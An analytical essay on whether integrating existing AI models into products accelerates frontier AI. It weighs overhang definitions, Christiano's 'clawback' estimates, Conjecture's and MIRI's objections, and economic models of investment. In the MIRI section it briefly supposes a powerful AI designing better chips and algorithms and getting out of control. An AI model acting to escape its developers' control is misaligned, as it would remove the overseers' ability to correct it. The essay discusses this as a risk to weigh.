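# Does building products on existing AI models speed up frontier AI progress?

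## What integration work is and what an overhang is

Integration means putting an existing AI model into a product, service or workflow without training a new frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. A bank that adds a chatbot to its app is doing integration. So is a startup that builds a coding assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic, which train frontier models. Products earn money, and some of that money pays for larger models, so people who think AI is already advancing too fast have wondered whether they should do this work.

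Integration work is often grouped with a different activity, trying to get more power out of a new language model (a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more text). For example, someone might make the model search through a tree of possible answers, or find a way to reach the same performance with a smaller training set. People in AI safety call this "consuming an overhang". An overhang is unused potential that people could quickly turn into AI capability once they try.

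The usual complaint against integration is that better AI products make AI more valuable relative to other things, which draws a little more investment into capabilities. Consuming an overhang has the same drawback, and it also speeds up AI research, because AI systems can already do some of that research and a stronger system can help more. It might speed up safety research by the same factor, but laws and institutions also need time to prepare, and faster research doesn't make them move faster. The main reason people give for using up an overhang early is that if it sits unused until algorithms are much better, it could lead to a jump in capability that nobody expected.

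One argument in defence of integration is that it might slow frontier progress. A firm that has built software on a model wants that model to stay available and keep behaving the same way, so it would rather see computing power go to maintenance than to new capabilities. The techniques it learned for getting more out of a weak model may also be useless on a stronger one that doesn't need them. The argument seems right about what the firm wants, but less right about the developer that rents it the model, which can keep an old model online for its customers while training a new one.

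### Training, post-training, inference and scaffolds

A company that sells document software to law firms might want the software to review contracts. For this, it uses a language model that a developer has already trained. To train the model, the developer ran thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicted text well. Training is the expensive step that produces a new frontier model.

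Post-training comes after the main training run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and further training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The legal-software company could do a little post-training itself, on contracts its lawyers have annotated.

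Inference is running a trained model. When a lawyer uploads a lease and asks whether the tenant may sublet, chips in a data centre compute the answer, and each new question takes more computation. So a popular product needs a lot of chips for as long as it stays popular, even if nobody trains a new model.

Most of the company's engineering goes into the scaffold (or harness), the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and steps to follow. The company's scaffold might split a 200-page agreement into parts, fetch similar clauses from a database, ask the model to draft an opinion, and then run the model again to check every citation. People tend to call the whole system an agent once the model has tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses roughly that definition.

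The same company can illustrate three kinds of slack.

- Suppose the contract reviewer works, but most of the lawyers who pay for it only use it to tidy up their emails. That is an adoption gap, the distance between what models can already do in practice and what people and firms use them for.
- Suppose the model could catch twice as many risky clauses with a better scaffold, which nobody has written yet. That is a software overhang: capability that an existing model could show with better prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training, but does not yet show.
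- A hardware overhang is computing hardware that exists, or that someone could soon buy, and that developers could quickly turn to training or running more powerful AI. The chips that serve the lawyers' questions may belong to it.

### Two meanings of "hardware overhang"

Training and running are different things to do with a chip, and the phrase "hardware overhang" has a separate history for each.

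*Hardware overhang*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, describes an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there are then probably a great many. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

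Better algorithms could make it possible to run many AI systems at once without new chips. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate has taken place, bases its definition on this possibility. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware made them roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms multiplied that speed by roughly 43,000.

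More recent writers usually use "overhang" to refer to training. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, complained that researchers were using several definitions. When he asked friends what the phrase meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so it matters little whether the claim is true. He suggested instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, though he preferred that people drop the term or define it every time. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the same year, uses a similar definition and applies it to a government that caps the computing power in a training run and later lifts the cap. Rapid progress follows only if the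 cap is lifted suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can also catch up to roughly where they would have been without it.

Whether extra computing power counts as overhang depends on how quickly it can become available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long different amounts take to arrive. Renting hundreds or a few thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, has involved almost no wait. It costs up to tens of millions of dollars and is enough for a training run of about 10^24 arithmetic operations, around the size of the run behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The largest runs need more than that. At the top of Epoch's range, where investment in computing power reaches about $300 billion, new chip factories have to be built, which takes four to five years. No amount of money can make that capacity available suddenly, so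 it makes little sense to count it as overhang.

The argument about integration uses the training meaning of overhang, which is the gap between the training runs developers do and the ones they could do at short notice. Products are said to draw money into training now that would otherwise have come later and faster, starting from a lower base. If that is right, integration narrows the gap. In AI Impacts' sense, the overhang concerns how many copies of a powerful system could run on the day it appears. Integration plausibly makes this overhang bigger, because every popular product needs inference chips, and someone could divert a large stock of them to running a new system.

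Even in the training sense, it isn't obvious that revenue uses up slack. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* mentions in passing that a rapid increase in funding could leave developers able to scale up training quickly. A surge of product revenue would then shrink the overhang or add to it depending on whether developers spend the money on training about as fast as it comes in.

A toy model makes this assumption easier to see. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* sets

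capabilities = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency),

with investment in dollars, hardware efficiency in arithmetic operations per dollar, and software efficiency in capability per operation. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities, so it makes no difference whether developers double their budget, double what each dollar buys or double what they get out of each operation. Each of the three has its own overhang, which the model treats as a fixed pool. The model is explicitly not a prediction, and some of its parameters are arbitrary, but the fixed pools are worth noticing. If the pools really are fixed, then whatever people use up today cannot feed a jump later, and the case for consuming overhangs follows almost by construction. If product revenue keeps refilling the investment pool, it doesn't follow.

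### Software overhang, the adoption gap and what companies call them

A rough way to tell software overhang from the adoption gap is to ask whether closing a given gap would require anyone to find out something new. A lawyer who switches on a feature that already works slightly narrows the adoption gap, while an engineer who works out how to make the model catch clauses it used to miss reduces a software overhang.

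*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to reducing an overhang this way, arguing that no clear line exists between eliminating capability overhangs and discovering new capabilities. A commenter replied that this was the point, since discovering a capability is how one eliminates the overhang. That reply works if the worry is a large jump later on, but it doesn't address the worry that AI gets more capable today, because an engineer's discovery has that effect too.

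Company executives have recently started using the term "overhang", mostly for something close to the adoption gap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "model overhang" in a blog post covered by Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* (31 December 2025). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, he meant capabilities that people will unlock only later, through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning or the right use cases. That definition covers both software overhang and the adoption gap.

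In January 2026 OpenAI began campaigning about a "capability overhang", which its documents define in slightly different ways. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, head of OpenAI's programme for governments, describes a gap between the people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else, which is a point about inequality.

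The figure OpenAI put forward fits Osborne's version best. It counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user. (OpenAI's own employees average fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber.) This compares users with each other and, as OpenAI concedes, doesn't measure how far anyone is from the limit of what the model can do. A heavy user may just have more work or harder work. A closer measure, from the same report, is that 19% of monthly active users on ChatGPT's paid business plan had never tried its data analysis feature.

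The technology analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical of this way of talking. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argues that a chatbot hasn't transformed people's lives if they open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. If he is right, some of the "gap" exists because people don't need the product very often, and teaching them to use it better won't close that part.

Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, the coding agent it sells. Half of all turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) last about 45 seconds or less, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jump at each new model release, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have been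 learning to trust the agent with longer jobs, which would mean an adoption gap was closing. But Anthropic was also improving the product during those months, and its data can't separate the two effects.

None of this is evidence that a leap in frontier capability is waiting to happen. If every subscriber started using ChatGPT like a power user tomorrow, the best model in the world would be no more capable. OpenAI would very likely earn more revenue and spend much more on inference.

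### Three questions, and the channels between products and the frontier

Arguments about integration tend to run together three questions which can have different answers.

- Does integration bring better frontier models sooner?
- Does it make later jumps in capability smaller?
- Is the sum of its effects good or bad?

Products could both speed up the frontier now and make later jumps smaller, with some of the time lost now regained through slower progress later. The share regained is the clawback. People who accept both effects can still disagree about the net effect, depending on whether they value a year now more or less than a year when AI is far more powerful. Someone who expects no clawback might still favour integration for what the products do for people.

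As for how a contract reviewer could possibly affect a frontier model, there are five main channels.

- Revenue and investment. Law firms pay the software company, the software company pays the developer for every query, and the developer can spend some of that on its next training run. Investors see the revenue and put in more.
- Competition. Fidji Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, predicts for OpenAI, where she is an executive, that the leader in AI will be whichever company turns frontier research into useful products. A developer that is losing customers might hurry its next model. It might also move researchers onto product work, which would have the opposite effect.
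- Usage data. When lawyers correct the model's mistakes they show where it is weak, and if the contract with the developer allows it, the corrections can go into post-training. Evans doubts that a bigger user base is worth much here if 80% of users turn up only a couple of times a week or less.
- Tools for AI research. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a study based on interviews with five AI researchers, lists code completion and automatic ratings for reinforcement learning among the ways existing systems already help. This depends heavily on the product. A coding agent can be useful inside the company that trains the next model, and Anthropic's staff do use Claude Code. A contract reviewer helps nobody train anything.
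- Published technique. If the software company writes up how its scaffold checks citations, frontier developers can read the write-up as easily as its competitors can, and may build the trick into their next model.

A channel can carry a lot of money or data in total while any one firm makes very little difference to it. A firm's own decision should depend on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if it acts and what would have happened otherwise. If this company had never built a contract reviewer, a competitor would quite possibly have sold the same law firms one that ran on the same model.

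## The argument that faster progress now means slower progress later

Suppose nobody else would have built the contract reviewer, and its revenue brings the next frontier model forward by a month. Later models might still arrive less than a month early, because other people might have done some of the extra work later anyway. With that work already done, progress after the next model would be slower than it would otherwise have been.

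Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave numerical estimates for this argument in 2023, though he was writing about publishing research rather than about products. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he urged ARC Evals, a team that tested what language models could do as agents, to publish more of its findings, even though readers might use them to build better agents. He argued partly that the world would lose less time because of better agents than people feared.

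### Why neglected work gives time back

Christiano notes that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, and agents mattered a lot for what AI could do, then a little extra money would buy a large improvement. This is a software overhang, which he compares to "dry tinder". As agents become more profitable, investment rises quickly and people find the easy improvements in a short time. Finding one of those improvements today makes AI better now but leaves fewer to find during the later rush.

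He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents slows it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. The half day comes partly from research on general-purpose agents and partly from the domain-specific work needed to make a valuable product in any field. Integration firms mostly do domain-specific work.

Suppose the legal-software company finds a way of checking citations that makes today's model about as capable as the one due in two months, and frontier developers would have found the same method a year from now. After that year the method makes no difference, because everybody would have had it anyway. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the whole two-month gain would be lost. But more impressive models would probably have led customers to pay more and developers to spend more on training during that year. If, say, a model due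 in 2030 arrives a month early as a result, only one of the two months is lost, which is a clawback of 0.5.

Christiano gave much the same explanation in a comment that year. He argued that progress also depends on growing budgets, better chips and people learning the field. Impressive AI speeds these up, but they also take time of their own, so each year that AI gets ahead brings them forward by less than a year.

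Half a day back for a whole day lost sounds like a bad trade. He thought it might be a fair one because a day when AI is very powerful is probably worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more. He expected technical safety work to increase radically once systems become risky, since researchers could then study failures in the lab instead of guessing at them. He also thought governments respond mostly to what AI can already do. By his reckoning an extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. (AI systems will do much of the research themselves later on, which also makes later time more valuable. He leaves this out, because it makes later time harder to win back by about as much.)

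He still called himself ambivalent about the net effect of speeding up agents. He said he would strongly discourage people from working on agents as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers will find the improvements anyway.

Christiano had used the argument before, to defend his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, from January 2023, responds to critics who said RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up frontier progress. Christiano replied that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would then have been faster and more abrupt, which would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He would also rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion,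 because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up quickly.

The value of trading faster progress now for slower progress later depends on the date. Christiano thinks humanity would have been safer if it had trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, with more researchers and worse computers, because going further would have been prohibitively expensive. By 2023 he thought acceleration was bad in expectation, because society had begun to prepare in earnest and developers were already on track to scale up through the next five orders of magnitude. In a comment, he estimated that acceleration went from good to bad around GPT-3, but said he might well decide later that this date was too early.

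### When the clawback is negative

For anyone selling a product, the most important part of the argument is Christiano's point, in a footnote, that the clawback must average zero over all forms of progress. If somebody made everything happen one day earlier, including the chip factories, the research and the training of new engineers, the whole history would shift by a day, and no later slowdown would offset the gain. So if some kinds of progress have a positive clawback, others must have a negative one.

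A negative clawback means that speeding up progress by a day now speeds it up by more than a day in total. Christiano expects this where investment is already high, because such fields can't easily expand later. He thinks the clawback is probably above zero for all software progress and all spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. Software can catch up quickly when it is profitable, but chip manufacturing can't, so an extra factory today still speeds up progress years later, when the easy software improvements have already been made.

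If AI companies buy every available GPU this year, they can train bigger models next year. To grow further, they need TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, to make more of them, and eventually to build new factories. Each step is slower than the one before. A rush to buy existing chips therefore leaves less spare supply for rapid growth later. Christiano counts this as a benefit, though he thinks the effect is stronger for agents.

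### The balance

Let *c* be the clawback and *v* the value of a later month, measured in present months. Bringing progress forward by one month costs one present month and gives back *c* later months, each worth *v*. The total change, in present months, is

*cv* − 1.

At *v* = 2, Christiano's guess, the result ranges from a decent gain to a large loss over fairly ordinary values of *c*. The other columns show the results if later time is worth the same as time now, or four times as much.

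| Clawback *c* | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

Christiano's two central guesses cancel exactly, so his ambivalence follows from his numbers. Across his range for the clawback, 0 to 0.9, the net value of acceleration runs from −1 to +0.8 if his other guess is held fixed. If later time is worth no more than present time, acceleration is a net loss at any clawback below 1. If the clawback is negative, valuing later time more makes the net loss larger, because acceleration then loses later time as well.

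Hardly any product works through software alone. Take an integration where 70% of the acceleration comes from better software, with a clawback of 0.5, and 30% comes from extra hardware that somebody builds because of the product's revenue, with a clawback of −0.5. These inputs are illustrative; Christiano gave no figure for hardware. The combined clawback is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.2,

and at *v* = 2 each month of acceleration costs 0.6 present months. A later month would have to be worth five present ones for this product to break even. With these inputs, moving another 10 percentage points of the effect from software to hardware takes 0.1 off the clawback. Pure software only just breaks even, so any induced hardware at all puts the total below zero.

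The balance is calculated per month of acceleration, and most products cause far less than a month. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT, then the most successful AI product. The critic guessed that it had added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept a 2–5% increase under that broad definition of AI investment, and thought it could bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole had an effect of one to four weeks. The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most AI investment, and because he gave some weight to ChatGPT having set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both sets of figures are guesses about the final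 effect on timelines, so they already account for any slower progress later. They suggest that a contract-review product with a few hundred customers has very little effect on frontier progress, whether it speeds it up or slows it down.

A looser argument for speed doesn't fit into this balance. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the opinions its author had heard, the view that fast work on capabilities makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than how long the whole period lasts. Someone who believes this could want to go faster even if the clawback were zero, with no later slowdown to offset the speedup. They would need to explain why smoother progress is worth having less time. The half-day estimate doesn't help them, because it concerns how much time is left, not how evenly capability grows.

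### Conjecture's reply, and what a head start does to an exponential

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI company Conjecture in February 2023, criticises Christiano's defence of RLHF, among other targets. It argues that closing an overhang is itself an advance in capabilities, and that the damage compounds. A graph shows two exponential curves, one of which gets a small early boost and reaches the level of a lethal AI much sooner.

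Several commenters objected that exponentials don't behave this way. If capability doubles every *d* days, a one-off gain of a fraction *g* brings every later milestone forward by

*d* × log₂(1 + *g*).

With a six-month doubling time, a 10% gain brings a milestone forward by about 25 days (183 × log₂ 1.1), whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. The vertical gap between the curves keeps growing, which makes the graph alarming, but the horizontal gap, which is the time gained, stays the same. The boost in Conjecture's graph looks small because it happens near the bottom of the curve. One commenter calculated that it was about a full doubling, and another that it amounted to a third to a half of all the time left. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound.

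Another commenter wondered whether faster-than-exponential growth might rescue the claim. I don't think the shape of the curve is the issue.

If the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, a jump ahead saves only the time the field would have needed to make the same gain. Under faster-than-exponential growth, an early 10% gain saves more days than a late one because the field is slower early on, but the number of days saved doesn't grow afterward.

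This answers Conjecture's point about compounding, but it doesn't support Christiano. On a curve like that nothing comes back either, so the clawback is zero and the balance is −1. The clawback is positive only if software gets ahead of something that proceeds at its own pace, such as chip production or the training of researchers, and then has to wait for it. Christiano mentions in a footnote that some people believe the reverse, that momentum makes progress today speed up progress tomorrow. He says that analysis on paper and the previous ten years of AI both point strongly the other way, but he doesn't set out the analysis.

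Conjecture and Christiano also disagreed about whether the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting held back progress. The method means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before everyone else, and that progress was drastically slower as a result. Once the method became public, developers trained models to use it. Christiano says several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3. In his view, it didn't spread because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well, so the delay barely slowed progress. The method did turn out to matter, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models are much better at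 hard problems. It's still unclear whether wider knowledge of it in 2020 would have brought those models any sooner.

### When closing an overhang would clearly be good

One commenter under Conjecture's post tried to say exactly when closing an overhang is obviously a good idea, and set two conditions. It must be extremely likely that somebody would close it sooner or later. And closing it early must have no effect on capabilities beyond that point, which means that

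- nobody spends more money sooner because the results look impressive,
- people don't discover anything extra by having the better system for longer, and
- the overhang isn't the only thing standing between the world and human-level AI.

The commenter illustrated the ideal case with a hypothetical button, in a world where human-level AI is certain to arrive in exactly *X* years. Pressing the button makes half of the remaining research happen at once. Nothing more happens for *X*/2 years, and then research resumes on the same track as before. The arrival date doesn't change, but people get years to study a more advanced system. In the terms used above, the clawback is 1, and the trade is good whenever later time is worth more than present time. At the other extreme, if the overhang is the only thing delaying human-level AI, closing it brings human-level AI immediately, and none of the lost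 time is recovered later.

Integration fits the condition about money poorly, since products are usually meant to bring in revenue. It may not meet the condition about extra discoveries either, because engineers who work with a model every day learn things about it. An unprofitable demonstration of what a model can do would resemble the button more than a successful product would.

An integration that fails these conditions isn't necessarily harmful, however. The commenter first suggested that anyone who can't be certain the conditions hold should leave the overhang alone. Another replied that this amounts to refusing any action with a downside, whatever its benefits. The first commenter then made a weaker claim, that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time. That claim depends on the sizes of *c* and *v*, which neither commenter had measured.

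### If demand for AI creates more chips

The arguments so far assume that the hardware supply grows at the same rate however much of it AI developers use. Critics on the same forums have since objected that this is no longer true. AI progress has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing, and companies are building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centres. If using chips causes people to make more of them, new production replaces the spare capacity that developers use up. One critic concluded that the hardware overhang argument had become almost indefensible.

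The objection is strong against the specific claim that developers should scale up quickly now to leave less unused hardware for later. If scaling up is what causes the hardware to be built, the policy creates the surplus it was meant to prevent. This also explains why the hardware share of a product's effect should have a negative clawback, meaning that it speeds up later progress instead of slowing it. For example, a factory that opens in 2030 because of demand in 2026 makes progress faster in the 2030s.

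How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. Epoch AI estimates that new chip factories take four to five years to build. If powerful AI is three years away, a factory ordered today will open too late to hasten it, and developers' spending now mostly draws on existing chips and production lines. If powerful AI is ten years away, the factory will have been running for about half that time. So the same product could have a positive clawback for someone who expects powerful AI soon and a negative one for someone who expects it later. Manufacturers can also switch existing lines to AI chips, which shortens the delay and strengthens the critics' case.

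This objection mostly doesn't apply to software. Once engineers have found a better way to check citations, nobody can find it again later, however many chips there are. But a better citation checker attracts more customers, who need more inference, so even a pure software improvement adds some demand for hardware. Estimating the size of that share requires figures on chip supply and spending. At the 30% in the example, it already outweighs the benefit.

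### If alignment is far off

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, rejects racing to avoid a hardware overhang in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It. "Hardware overhang" here refers to the hardware used to run AI. Supporters of racing argue that if the smartest systems always need most of the world's computers to run, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, so people have time to adapt.

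MIRI gives several reasons to think this argument fails. Intelligence may have thresholds, as the step from chimpanzees to humans suggests, and one AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computers might be clever enough to design algorithms and chips that make a thousand faster ones possible. Large efficiency gains seem possible, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if training is what needs all the hardware, the developer can use that hardware to run a great many copies as soon as training ends, so racing won't have removed the overhang.

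MIRI's main objection is that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that building more powerful AIs as early as possible doesn't teach anyone how. This is an argument for a lower *v*, since later months are worth double only if people can do much better safety work in them. If the problem needs decades of research that has to happen in order, a month near the end is worth about as much as a month now, and acceleration is a net loss at any clawback below 1. The thresholds weaken the case for acceleration further, because a month regained after an AI has got out of control is worth nothing.

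Christiano argues for having more time later because he expects, by contrast, that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Neither side can say how quickly safety research improves as models do, which makes it harder to judge between them. MIRI is also arguing against racing, which is much more drastic than integrating existing models into products. A person could fully agree with that argument and still think that a product that reviews contracts does little harm.

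MIRI notes on the same page that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then set out to build far more computing hardware. MIRI takes this as proof that the argument was an excuse. Altman's conduct is a good reason not to defer to him on the subject, but it is not evidence about whether the clawback for software is 0.5.

### Facts and values

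How much a later slowdown offsets faster progress now is a factual question, but a hard one, because answering it means comparing the world with one where the work never happened. How far chip supply responds to demand, whether chain-of-thought prompting would have spread sooner, and how much more useful safety research becomes near the end are also factual questions, and people with the same values could disagree about all of them.

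The argument depends partly on people's values, because these shape what they want the extra time for. In an essay on deliberate slowing from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, lists overhangs among the ways that slowing could backfire. He also points out that delay does harm even when everything goes well. If safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths, people die while they wait for it. How fast the risk from AI falls with each year of delay therefore matters more than how high it is to begin with. He puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1% a year.

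These figures can go into the balance. Acceleration brings safe superintelligence, if it comes, 1 − *c* months sooner. If *b* is what a month of waiting costs, in present months, the total becomes

*cv* − 1 + *b*(1 − *c*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year now lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. Then *b* is 0.1 for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run, and 0.75 for someone who cares only about whether people alive today survive. The product with a clawback of 0.2 is then at −0.52 for the first person and exactly 0 for the second, so they disagree about the product even though they agree on every fact. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks that a few years of well-run delay would probably be worthwhile.

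People also disagree about what to do when the numbers are this uncertain. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asks for an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety, because money and prestige already favour capabilities work and any one group can go ahead without the others' consent. Some safety researchers replied that the social pressure in their own circles is against capabilities work. Christiano, writing about whether to publish evaluations, wanted people to go by their best estimate of harms and benefits, since keeping the public ignorant could also be catastrophic and no option is safe by default. A trade that could come out anywhere from −1 to +0.8 would fail Conjecture's standard, but under Christiano's it would be roughly neutral and the decision would depend on the work's other effects.

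## What economic models and past technologies suggest

Christiano's half-day estimate depends on his own judgement of how much money and effort better AI attracts. Economists have studied that response in older technologies, and researchers have tried to estimate it for AI using two models of AI growth.

### Applications and the technology underneath

Economists call steam engines, electric motors and computer chips general-purpose technologies because each found uses in many industries and kept improving for decades as those uses spread. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled how improvements in such a technology and in its applications encourage each other in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). For example, better chips make it more profitable to design products around them, and those products increase chip sales, which makes it more profitable to improve the chips.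 Frontier models and the software built on them fit this pattern.

Suppose 100 companies sell software that runs on one developer's model. Each pays the developer $1 million a year for every point of the model's quality, on some scale, and reaching *z* points costs the developer 5*z*² million dollars a year. With *n* applications, the developer's yearly profit in millions is

*nz* − 5*z*²,

which is highest at *z* = *n*/10, so the developer aims for 10 points. A contract reviewer then becomes the 101st application, and the best choice rises to 10.1. If every software company earns $0.5 million per point after paying the developer, the other 100 gain $5 million a year between them. The company behind the contract reviewer earns $5.05 million, and only $50,000 of that comes from its own effect on the model. It decides whether to build by comparing the $5.05 million with its costs, and the $5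 million that goes to everybody else doesn't enter into it.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both the core technology and its applications improve too little and too late, because each side ignores the benefits of its work to the others. Someone who thinks frontier AI is already moving too fast would count the extra tenth of a point as a harm, but the company has as little reason to consider harms to others as benefits to them. It also can't learn the size of the effect from its own accounts.

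The better model also attracts more applications. If each extra point brings in five, the first tenth of a point brings in half an application, which adds another 0.05 points, and so on, for a total of 0.2 points. If each point brought in ten, the total would keep growing until something outside the example, such as a shortage of chips or customers, stopped it. But a contract-review application that only takes customers from a rival on the same model does not change *n*.

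All this can take a long time. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* presents a growth model from the same literature in which each new generation of a general-purpose technology first draws investment into the things people need to use it. Output grows slowly or even falls during that phase, and growth picks up only once enough of those things exist. The history of electrification may fit this pattern. If AI follows it, much of the product revenue will arrive years after the models that made it possible, and until then developers will have to pay for training with money from investors who expect that revenue. Integration would then affect the frontier largely by changing what investors expect.

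### Bigger markets and new drugs

The strength of the loop depends on how much a bigger market increases innovation. This is hard to measure because innovation can also enlarge a market, as when a good new drug expands the market for drugs of its kind. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem by using changes in the age makeup of the US population. Different age groups take different drugs, so when a large generation reaches middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grows without any drug company causing it. They found that a 1% increase in potential market size led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs in that category. The result mostly held when they accounted for earlier trends and changes in research technology.

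An effect of that size can only hold for small changes, because otherwise doubling a market would multiply the number of new drugs by 32. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated a far weaker response. They found that a 1% larger market led to about 0.25% more new chemical entities, which implies a 19% increase if the market doubles. New chemical entities are a narrower category than all non-generic drugs, but this probably doesn't explain a twentyfold gap, since Acemoglu and Linn also report a large effect on new molecules.

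Basic research may not respond to a larger market at all. Medicare Part D gave older Americans insurance for prescription drugs, which enlarged the market for the drugs they take. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no causal link between market size and biomedical research in the decade after the program began.

A frontier model is closer to a new drug than to basic research, because its developer sells it directly. So a bigger market for AI probably brings more work on models, as a bigger market did for drugs. But the effect may differ in size. Drug companies can move chemists from one disease to another, so part of the increase in a growing category may come at the expense of the others. A bigger market for AI as a whole speeds up the frontier only if it brings in people and money from outside the field, or if developers move them to training from other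 work. Ageing is also predictable decades ahead, so drug companies can plan for it, whereas few people foresaw how many customers would want a chatbot. And a count of new drugs doesn't measure how good they are, while frontier progress depends only on how good the best model is.

### The investment rule in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes this loop in a model of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for computing hardware and for research that improves hardware and software. Both increase effective computing power, which is raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As effective computing power grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people do for pay, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

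GATE contains no competing companies. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other capital so as to make people as well off as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less. In effect, the planner puts money into AI until another dollar there adds no more to wellbeing than a dollar of consumption today. The main brake is the cost of expanding quickly. If *x* is the amount of new hardware relative to the amount that already exists, multiplied by a constant, each unit costs

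((1 + *x*)^χ − 1) / (χ*x*)

times its ordinary price. The parameter χ sets how steeply the cost rises, and Epoch AI considers values above 2. At χ = 3, hardware costs 2.3 times its ordinary price when *x* is 1, and seven times when *x* is 3.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that even with that brake, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners. The figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that.

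Potlogea and Ho then tried two changes that could lower investment in the model. They first assumed that the planner sees only a tenth of the true effect of research spending, because real companies can't capture most of the benefits of their discoveries. This barely changed the initial investment, perhaps because it lowers the apparent value of research but not of chips. They then added uncertainty about how far automation can go, and investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still far more than anyone spends. They could not work out which missing factor explains the difference. They also consider the model's default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

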